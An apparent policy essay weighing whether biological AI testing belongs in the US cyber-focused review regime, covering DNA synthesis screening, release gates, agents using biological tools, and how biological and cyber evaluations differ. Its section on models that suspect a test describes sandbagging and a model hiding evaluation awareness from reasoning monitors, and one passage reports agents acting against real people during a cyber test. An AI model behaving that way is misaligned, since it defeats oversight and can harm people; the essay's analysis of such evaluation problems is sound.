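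Supporters of a shared regime have a good answer to the drug-discovery example, which is that one designation can depend on more than one test. Suppose officials score models out of ten in both biology and hacking, and set the threshold at seven. The drug-discovery model gets nine for biology and two for hacking. If officials average the scores, it gets 5.5 and is not covered. If a seven in either subject is enough, it is covered. Bearman does not say how officials should combine results, but a shared regime would need the second rule to cover models like this one.

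The same approach can partly answer the objection about response plans. Officials could use a single designation for any model that needs attention, then follow a different plan depending on the reason. A model designated for hacking would go to companies that can patch their software, and one designated for biology would prompt a warning to DNA synthesis companies and health agencies. Supporters of a shared regime would be conceding a good deal, since biology would then have its own tests, experts and plan. The camps would still disagree about who makes the decision and who controls the money.

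On the first of those, supporters of a separate regime currently have the stronger argument. If officials simply added biology to the present designation, the director of the NSA would have the final say on biological danger without having to consult a health agency. Mingyan Liu already objects to this arrangement for cyber, arguing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same official should not both set the standard and decide which models meet it without outside validation. The objection is stronger in biology, where the NSA cannot claim to be the government's leading expert. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, but the centres Liu names have experience in AI and cybersecurity, so a biological version would need to find others.

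Competition for money and attention may be a bigger problem. Nitansha Bansal, also of the Atlantic Council, thinks the administration is right to concentrate on cyber because those risks are more immediate and bear more directly on national security. Many officials presumably agree. If they ran a shared regime, they would tend to postpone biology testing whenever time or staff ran short, and biology would have no separate budget to protect it. A rule could guard against this. Hopkins writes that one of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's main recommendations for the AI Action Plan was to require CAISI to prioritize biosecurity risks. That would help, although an agency can often satisfy a duty to prioritize something without spending much on it.

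Advocates of a separate regime can also cite deBlanc-Knowles's warning in their favor. They can argue that the confusion she describes arises because two parts of government now test the same thing, and that a clean division would fix it as well as a merger would. If one agency handled all biology testing and another handled all cyber testing, a developer would know whom to call about each.

That reply works for telephone calls but less well for access to the model. To measure what a model can do, testers in either field may need a version without its safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave its outside testers an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. Each additional organization with access to such a version adds to the risk that it could leak or be misused. Separate regimes would have to agree on common arrangements for access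 and security, and would then already share much of the process.

Supporters of a shared regime also argue that if biology deserves its own regime because it has its own experts and evidence, then so do chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and models that conduct research by themselves. Each new regime would probably arrive after a model had caused widespread alarm, as the cyber process did after Claude Mythos Preview. Supporters of a separate biological regime can reply that biology is exceptional because an outbreak could spread by itself and kill very large numbers of people. But they then need to argue for that exception, since the need for specialist knowledge is not enough to establish it.

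### The facts on which the choice turns

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much confusion among developers is worth tolerating to protect a budget for biology. Much of it depends on facts that people could find out:

- **Whether biological and hacking abilities rise together.** Suppose developers release ten models in a year, of which three are dangerous in cyber and three in biology. If they are the same three models, the existing designation catches them all, and adding biology creates no extra cases. If they are six different models, the cyber test misses half of them, and a shared regime must handle twice as many cases as the present one. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump, but its report deals only with biology. A proper answer would need scores for the same models on both kinds of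 test, and the government's cyber scores are secret.

- **What the federal framework already allows.** If its unpublished terms let government biologists examine a covered model, a shared regime partly exists and needs only a biological way in. If the terms restrict officials to cyber tests, widening the process would mean renegotiating with the companies.

- **How long a useful biological test takes.** SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Its early findings led OpenAI to correct a weakness in the model's refusals. Benchmarks and checks of safeguards can therefore fit inside the order's 30 days. A long trial with people cannot, and Bearman notes that outside evaluators have sometimes had too little time to reach firm conclusions. The more a biological judgement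 depends on such trials, the worse the cyber timetable suits it.

- **How many people can do the work, and how far their skills overlap.** If most of the effort goes into preparing the model and running software, one team can serve both fields. If most of it goes into judging whether an answer would work at a laboratory bench, a shared regime saves much less than its supporters hope.

- **How closely a biological score tracks real danger.** Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the distance between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. If that distance is large, officials cannot simply place a biological score beside a cyber score and apply the same kind of threshold to both. They would need biologists to interpret the result, which favours separate judgement even within a shared process.

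- **Whether CAISI will still be in a position to take the job.** Axios reported that CAISI had to take down its announcement of new testing agreements soon after posting it, while the White House was working on the order. A Commerce Department spokesperson would not explain why the order gave the centre no role. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer who served in the Obama administration, told Axios that people would wonder whether officials were reducing CAISI's role or merely redefining it. *Deterrence by Resilience* and the CSIS proposal both look to CAISI, and a shared regime outside the NSA would probably need it too. If its role is shrinking, the government would first have to rebuild it or find another home for biological testing.

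## The case against making release depend on biological tests

A developer can test a model for biological capabilities, find something worrying and release the model anyway. A release gate would prevent this by delaying or blocking release after a bad result. Critics of a gate doubt that so much should depend on the results, or that general-purpose models are the right place to intervene, but they seldom object to the tests themselves.

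### Controls on DNA instead of models

On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed the cyber order, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for a law on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online from companies that build it to a requested sequence. Before shipping an order, a company would have to check it for dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. It would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. In their letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the executives also asked for similar checks on machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, but they did not ask for tests of their own models.

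Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that two think tanks organized the letter. Leaders of several DNA manufacturers signed it, as did Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. People who disagree this much about AI could sign the same letter because, in its words, "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI". The signatories call the evidence on what AI means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

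The main attraction of controlling materials is that a DNA company only has to judge an order and a customer, whereas officials who decide whether a model can be released have to judge how dangerous it is. Suppose two people place the same dangerous order, one after months with a chatbot and the other after months in a university library. A good screening system should stop both, but a test of the chatbot could only have affected the first. Screening also works the same way whether the chatbot was American or foreign, and whether or not its developer tested it well. And it acts on the physical work, where trials suggest that a lack of hands-on skill still holds novices back.

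The letter supports making screening mandatory now, whatever Congress later decides about models. AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry would have to carry out, but that industry asked for it too, so the letter is hard to dismiss as an attempt to shift responsibility. It is also not an argument against testing models, and one signatory, Ben Mueller, runs SecureBio, which tests them.

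Congress already had a bill to do this. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It would require companies to screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the goal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

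It had still not become law in mid-November. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, urge Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when that Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names congressional gridlock as an obstacle even though the industry and national security officials of both parties favour screening. Making the release of AI models depend on biological tests has far more opponents, so its supporters have little reason to expect Congress to act faster on it.

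On 5 November the White House, acting on its own, issued a policy that requires scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NIST must verify the suppliers' screening systems. An institution that violates the policy can become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Severance and Jordan welcome the penalties but point out that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening.

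Other specialists doubt that screening is enough on its own. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*, relays the views of two of them. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the policy real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate outbreaks. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also proposes that the government develop screening that uses AI, because present systems compare orders with lists of known dangers and will probably miss some AI-designed ones over time.

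The most telling doubts about screening come from its own advocates. Joshua Monrad co-founded Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, and signed the June letter. In November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI may make many current screening systems inadequate unless they are updated. They remain optimistic that better systems will work, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

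The obvious reply is to use both safeguards on models and screening. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative and also signed the letter, wants screening to be part of a layered defence. She mentions managed access, which limits who can use a risky tool, as another layer. If safeguards and screening would each stop half of all attempts at misuse on their own, together they would stop three quarters, provided they failed for unrelated reasons. If the people who got past the first were also more likely to get past the second, the total would be lower.

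AI could create such a link, since a more capable model may weaken both layers at once. The people who run screening could then use test results to learn when their systems need an upgrade. This is a good reason to test models and share the results, but neither requires a release gate.

### Delay, China and the fear of licensing

Advocates of DNA screening have largely given up on voluntary rules. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* concludes that two decades of promoting them have not produced enough coverage. Another signatory of the June letter argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a binding rule also needs audits and consequences. Much of this seems to apply to AI, where a company that tests carefully competes with others that may not. The administration has nevertheless kept its testing of models voluntary.

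The main argument against making release depend on biological tests is that it could threaten America's lead in AI. President Trump gave this reason on 21 May, when he called off the signing of an earlier draft of the order hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). In the opening lines of the order he signed in June, the White House likewise credits America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

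The May draft was also voluntary, but it gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while the June order allows 30. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams write in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the cut was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials who shared the industry's fear of regulation.

If a company releases a major model every three months, a 90-day wait before release means that each model reaches the public about when its successor would otherwise have come out. A 30-day wait delays models less, especially if officials test while the developer is still making its own final checks. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who once advised a Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release is a "reasonable idea" but could greatly harm innovation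 if the review takes too long. This is a reason to run quick biological tests at release and the slow trials at other times.

A second worry is that voluntary testing might not stay voluntary. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, lobbied Trump against the May draft, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the draft.

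Some in the administration wanted licensing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had compared vetting AI models to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded publicly that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Sacks's first fear soon looked well founded, when the government stepped in over Fable and GPT-5.6 in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written that month, concludes that the order had in fact set up an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, reached much the same conclusion. The consultancy Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and give Chinese developers an advantage in selling rival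 models abroad.

But these events don't show that a mandatory test leads to licensing, because no mandatory test existed. The process was voluntary, and officials still intervened, with export controls in one case and a request in the other. A law stating which results allow a release might have protected the companies better, since they could have pointed to it. It might also have given officials a permanent office that routinely refused releases. We can't tell from one summer's events which is more likely, but they weaken the assumption that a voluntary process keeps the government out.

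*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026), by a staff member of a business and human rights centre at New York University, replies to the administration that a voluntary process cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Such a process works with the companies that cooperate today, but it cannot restrain a company that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or changes its mind. This argument is convincing for reckless American companies but weaker for foreign ones, because an American law could keep a Chinese developer from selling a model in the United States but not from releasing it elsewhere.

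The article is also about cyber, where its author thinks a mandatory process is workable because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a software flaw. The author says it is far more contested whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The article's point about unwilling developers therefore applies to biology, but its claim that a mandatory process would be practical does not. If experts cannot agree on which biological score is too high, making release depend on that score will sometimes hold back a harmless model and sometimes let a dangerous one through.

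A law could require developers to test their models for biological capabilities and report the results to the government, without requiring the models to pass. Under a voluntary process, a developer that would rather not test can decline, and nobody learns what its model can do. A duty to test and report would prevent this, but the developer could still release the model without the approval that a gate would require. Such a duty answers most of the Just Security objection and doesn't need an agreed pass mark. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them.

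Recent American proposals tend to go further:

- In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government. Audits of AI models, ARI (2026) and its co-signers wrote, "must be both mandatory and conducted independently".
- That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported from a Reuters story.
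- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that holds the DNA screening bill, released principles for AI legislation in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the campaign group proposed on 4 December, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute names biological weapons among its reasons.

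The public may be more willing than the administration to accept making release depend on tests. In a poll of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute released in May, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block a model that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and pollsters rarely mention a rule's drawbacks in their questions. But Mehta and Williams also find that most Americans want federal regulation even if it slows innovation. They argue that distrust could damage the industry, whose high valuations depend on people adopting its products.

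### Specialised models and the agents that use them

Even a strict gate might apply to the wrong models. According to Hopkins, general language models mostly increase the number of people who could cause harm, while some biological models could make the worst harm more severe. Someone who mainly fears a pandemic worse than any natural one might want officials to start with the biological models. A gate for general-purpose models would not cover biological models, many of which anyone can already download for free.

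This is a good argument for a wider regime, such as the 2023 Biden order or the CSIS proposal, both of which cover specialised models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend measures on biological data and DNA synthesis. None of this implies that general-purpose models should go untested. Requiring specialised models to pass tests before release would be awkward, though, because the people who release them are often academics with no legal department, and the rules could burden a lot of ordinary research.

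General-purpose models and specialised biological models are also becoming harder to separate. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a general-purpose model, that can plan a task, use other software and carry out many steps with little supervision. That software may include specialised biological models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief published on 31 July, considers what could go wrong when agents use them.

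Specialised tools are hard to use because a person has to know which one suits the task, prepare the data in the right form and make sense of a technical result. An agent could do much of this. A statistics package is of little use to someone who has never studied statistics, but the same package becomes useful once an assistant can run it and explain the output. Similarly, the Forum argues, a general-purpose model can widen access to biological tools without advancing biology. It cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and operate several such tools for initial tasks. The Forum also worries that agents could help experts coordinate several tools and achieve things that would otherwise be impractical.

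If the Forum is right, the case for exempting general-purpose models from testing is weak. A general-purpose agent may be what enables a novice to use a specialised model, so testing only specialised models would miss the change that matters most. The Forum wants evaluators to test the two together, since neither may look dangerous alone. The brief is somewhat more credible because it assigns part of the work to the Forum's own members, who build general-purpose models and might have preferred to direct attention to other people's tools. However, the Forum says only that some developers may be "well-positioned" to do the evaluations and does not propose making them mandatory.

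Testing combinations would be a lot of work. Five general-purpose models and twenty biological tools need 25 tests if evaluators test each separately, but 100 if they test every model with every tool. An agent may also use several tools at once, which would add more combinations. The Forum points out that tools differ greatly in risk. If only three of the twenty were worrying, evaluators would have 15 pairs to test.

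Timing is a harder problem for a release gate. Suppose a general-purpose model passes its biological tests in March and goes on sale. In June a research group publishes a powerful new tool that the model can operate. The combination may now be dangerous, although the developer has changed nothing and the March result was correct. Testing only at release would miss this danger. Officials would have to require new tests whenever an important tool appeared, or rely on developers to monitor how customers use their models.

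The Forum recommends that developers monitor how their models are used, with different methods from those they use for chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across many steps rather than a single question and answer. Such monitoring is possible only while the model runs on computers that the developer or a cooperating company controls. Once people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer can no longer see what they do with it or withdraw it. The case for making release depend on tests is therefore stronger for openly released models, but Protect Democracy's description suggests that the federal framework leaves them out.

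## How biological tests differ from cyber tests

Whether biology needs its own regime depends partly on how much its tests differ from cyber tests. A cyber tester can build a practice network, let the model attack it and check whether the attack worked. Doing the same with a disease would be irresponsible, so biological testers rely on written answers and harmless substitutes. Someone must then judge how much the answers would help an attacker.

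A cyber test can show directly whether an attack works. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The designers of Zero Energy planted no deliberate way in, and the models had no human help. Both succeeded in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute could see that the model's plan of attack had worked, so it didn't have to ask experts whether the plan looked plausible.

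### One model, two sets of tests

Developers usually release a new model with a system card explaining how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers both biological and cyber tests in detail. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic ran the tests below on Mythos or on an earlier version with no safeguards.

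| Field | Test | What the model or its users do | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks | Software checks 16 separate steps |
| Cyber | OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source programs, without hints | Five fixed grades, from a crash to control of the program |
| Cyber | Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into attacks | No progress, partial control or a working attack |
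| Cyber | ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into attacks | The model must obtain a secret, then an AI judge checks how it did so |
| Biology | Red-teaming | Experts and non-experts work through harmful scenarios with the model | Experts rate uplift from 0 to 4 and feasibility from 0 to 3 |
| Biology | Tabletop exercise | Teams plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease | Independent experts grade the plans |
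| Biology | Long virology tasks | Complete planning tasks with many steps | A score above 0.80 counts as notable |
| Biology | Virology questions | Answer multiple-choice questions with images | Comparison with the experts' average |
| Biology | DNA design | Design DNA on a computer | Software applies five criteria |
| Biology | RNA design | Predict and improve how RNA sequences perform | Comparison with laboratory data and with 57 people |
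| Biology | Virus shell prediction | Predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Comparison with laboratory data and with an existing model |

Each cyber test checks whether a specific event happened. In the Firefox test, for example, the model must copy a secret file, which it can do only if its attack works. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. ExploitBench repeats its checks with the computer's memory arranged differently, so the model can't pass by reusing an answer that happened to work once.

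Each biological test covers only part of what someone would have to do to cause harm, and none has an equivalent of the copied file in the cyber tests. Anthropic describes two of the biological tests, the RNA and virus shell tests, as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of a model's ability to design or predict biological sequences.

Those two tests are the biological tests most similar to cyber tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished laboratory data, and graders compared the model's predictions with them. The scoring is as mechanical as in cyber, but only because someone had already done the experiments. Running the attack in a cyber test shows whether it works, whereas a biological test needs a laboratory to find the answer in advance. For the most dangerous questions, it would be wrong to run those experiments.

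Automatic scoring is much less reliable when it isn't based on laboratory results. In the DNA design test, software scores the designs without anyone building them. Anthropic thinks the software may fail some approaches that would work and pass some that would not, and plans to drop the test.

### Judges, comparison groups and cost

When neither software nor laboratory data can determine a score, testers rely on people's opinions. The biology experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two gave it a 3, meaning that it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it a 0. Their average was 2, although none of them chose that score. With so few people, we can't tell whether the expert who gave it a 0 used the model badly or noticed problems that the other two missed.

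A model's confident tone may also sway a person judging a biological test, but it doesn't help the model copy a secret file in a cyber test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 offered optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and that people who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors.

ExploitGym is a partial exception among the cyber tests. After the model Anthropic is testing obtains the secret, the same model judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. A lenient judge could inflate the score by accepting attacks that used a different flaw, but an attack that didn't obtain the secret would still count as a failure.

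Biological tests also depend more on human comparison groups. Anthropic treats a score on the virology questions as notable if it reaches the experts' average, which is 22%. Without that figure, a reader might think 30% was a poor score. The four cyber tests have no human comparison group. They don't need one to show that an attack works, but they would need one to measure uplift.

Automated biological and cyber tests differ less in time and cost than one might expect. Anthropic allows the model two or six hours for an ExploitGym problem, two hours for the RNA test and 24 hours for the virus shell test. Tests involving people take more work. In the tabletop exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked alongside specialists in language models for 16 hours, and independent experts graded the plans. Repeating that exercise 250 times would be impractical. Cyber testing also needs people to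 test safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards.

Because human tests are expensive, developers skip them when they think they can. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains only automated biological tests. The company left out expert red-teaming and trials with people because it judged Opus 5 no more capable than Mythos 5, an earlier model. But Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly higher.

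Anthropic's published reason for ranking Opus 5 lower is mainly a small experiment in which a model had a day and $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale.

The cyber tests showed a clear difference between the same two models. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete attacks on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99. In the Firefox test, the figures were 221 and 131, out of 250 attempts each. Anthropic may well be right that Mythos 5 is also stronger in biology, but its main published evidence for this comes from three runs, whereas the cyber comparison draws on hundreds.

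Cyber testers can measure more precisely than biological testers, but both still need judgement to work out from a score how dangerous a model is. Anthropic has two risk tiers for cyber. A model in the lower tier gives real help with known methods of attack but depends on people for large operations, while one in the higher tier conducts whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, despite its 98% on the Firefox test, because it had not yet seen the model develop anything new. Three weeks later, Anthropic used similar reasoning in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document.

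Cyber testers can usually publish more than biological testers can. The flaws in the Firefox test were in version 147, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Describing an attack on a flaw does less harm once most people have installed the fix, but a description of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could stay useful to an attacker for decades. Anthropic published its experts' ratings and the scale they used, but not the scenarios they rated, so outsiders can't check whether they would have given the same ratings. Cyber testing is not always more open, though, since the federal government's cyber benchmark is classified.

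### What 30 days of early access buys

If Ferren is right, the early access in the June order is meant to give defenders time to fix their software. Anthropic tried something similar in April. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company kept the model from general release, largely because of its hacking abilities, and offered it only for cybersecurity use to organizations that maintain important software. Defenders can use such a model to find weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and then repair them.

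Firefox is a small example of how fixing software flaws can protect people from later models. Claude Opus 4.6 found the crashes in version 147, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version. Mythos 5.1, which did not exist when Mozilla wrote the fix, can now turn those crashes into working attacks almost every time, but people who have updated their browsers are safe from them.

Biology has nothing quite like this. Suppose testers discover, 30 days before a model's planned release, that it gives excellent help with a known disease. Hospitals could order more protective equipment, and health agencies could check their stocks of medicines. But no one could develop a new vaccine, test it and give it to a whole population in that time.

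In the tabletop exercise, teams with Mythos 5.1 had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an imaginary disease, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Models can therefore speed up defensive work in biology as well. But somebody would still have to breed the crop, test it in fields and get it to farmers, which would probably take years.

This contrast is broadly right but too simple on both sides. In cyber, 30 days is often not enough. A browser that updates itself is an easy case, but hospitals and factories run equipment that their owners update rarely or never. Anthropic has acted as if a month were too short. Nearly five months after announcing Mythos Preview, it still blocked many cyber tasks in Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, and reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. New models also create new work. On OSS-Fuzz, where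 the software is fully patched, Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets, up from 13 for Mythos 5.

Some useful biological measures are quick. For example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after SecureBio's early findings. Anthropic restricted access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology research abilities before release, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. DNA companies might also be able to update their screening software within a month if testers told them what had changed.

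Early access can also give the government the advance view of dangers that Bearman wants, whether or not there is something to patch.

Early access lets outsiders fix their own software in cyber, but in biology it mainly lets the developer fix the model. That is still useful, but different recipients should get access. A DNA company or a health agency probably needs only a warning and the relevant test results, and giving it the model would add a risk of leaks for little benefit. Fixing the model also achieves much less if the developer then releases it openly, because users can often remove the safeguards.

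### Problems that both kinds of test share

Cyber tests use stand-ins too. The Firefox test leaves out several of the browser's defences, including the barrier that normally confines an attack to one part of the program. In the British test, as Thesis9 points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Both tests also ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face. Mythos 5.1's 98% therefore doesn't measure how often it could take over a stranger's laptop.

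Cyber testers can close this gap more easily than biological testers. They can switch the browser's other defences back on or hire a security team to watch the network, then run the test again. Biological testers can't add what their tests leave out, because it is the dangerous laboratory work.

But realistic cyber tests carry risks. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but removes tools that an attacker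 would use.

Weak elicitation affects tests in both fields, but the effect is easier to measure in cyber. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1's average rose from 11.8 to 12.6 steps out of 16 when Anthropic told it to keep going whenever it stopped early. A company can run that comparison without recruiting anyone. In biology, the red-teamers used an early version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, which still occasionally refused biological tasks. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, and says these concerns modestly reduce its confidence in the assessment. It would have to bring the experts back to find out how much they mattered.

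Both fields also have tests that have become too easy. Anthropic has dropped the cyber benchmark CyberGym because the best models score near the maximum, and scores on the Firefox test can't rise much further. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier British range, a small and weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, the institute reported that models had beaten its hardest range. The best models have scored well above the experts' average on the virology questions for some time.

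A top score means something different in each field. A model that reaches the maximum on a cyber test can at least carry out the attack it tests, and testers can build a harder target. A maximum score on a set of biology questions shows that the questions are too easy, but not whether the model's help would matter in a laboratory.

Tests with human graders leave more room for scores to rise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a 16-hour exercise with the newer Mythos 5.2, where no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These figures are educated guesses, since no group did the work without a model. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but is not convinced that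 the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. It might refuse a task it would otherwise do, or do the task badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers look for signs of suspicion partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models, and thought it unlikely that this had seriously distorted the results. The company responded mainly by making the tests more realistic, using its own code and real working sessions. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. Anthropic also found that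 the model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model with that skill could suspect it was being tested without writing this in its reasoning.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of how models behave, such as whether they deceive users, rather than tests of what they can do in biology or hacking. We therefore don't know how much awareness of being tested affects capability scores. If it does, low scores are less reliable than high ones, because a model can fail on purpose in either field but can't fake a working cyberattack. High biology scores are a little less reliable than high cyber scores, since a persuasive plan might impress graders even if it wouldn't work.

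Biological tests are also harder to make realistic. A cyber tester can give the model real code and describe the task as ordinary security work, which it often is. A request for help with a biological weapon is likely to arouse suspicion however the tester words it. Harmless stand-ins partly avoid this problem, an advantage over more direct questions.

### Separate tests or separate regimes

Most of these differences justify separate tests, but not a separate agency or law for each field. Biologists should write and grade the biological tests, compare the results with what people can do, and use laboratory data where they exist. Anthropic tests for both dangers before releasing a model and publishes the results in one document. The British institute has separate teams for the two fields within one organisation. Keeping the testers together also helps with the problems they share, because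 a team that finds a better way to elicit a model's abilities or spot sandbagging can pass it on.

The need for expert judgement matters more to the choice of regime, but less than the contrast between software checks and human graders suggests. Anthropic's tiers suggest that deciding when a model has become a cyber danger takes specialists, as it does in biology, so a cyber agency could not simply apply a threshold mechanically. The practical question is whether the person who makes the final decision has to consult the right specialists. Under the June order, that person is the director of the NSA, who does not have to consult a biologist.

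The stronger reasons for separate rules are timing and how early access is used. Because long studies with people don't fit into 30 days, a biological regime would need to say when a developer may rely on results from an older model, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. It would also need its own list of organizations that should get a warning instead of a copy of the model. One office could administer both sets of rules, but adding only a biological benchmark to the present order would not provide the rules that biological testing needs.

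## What biological benchmarks measure

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, far outscores the typical expert on every test of biological knowledge in SecureBio's report. People in the field rarely dispute results like this one, but they disagree about how much danger the results indicate. Any rule that required action above a certain score would depend on how scores relate to danger.

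Published benchmarks are of three broad types. Knowledge benchmarks consist of hard questions about biology research and laboratory work. Agentic benchmarks give a model software tools and a multi-step task, then score what it produces. Refusal benchmarks mix dangerous requests with harmless ones and measure how often the model refuses each kind.

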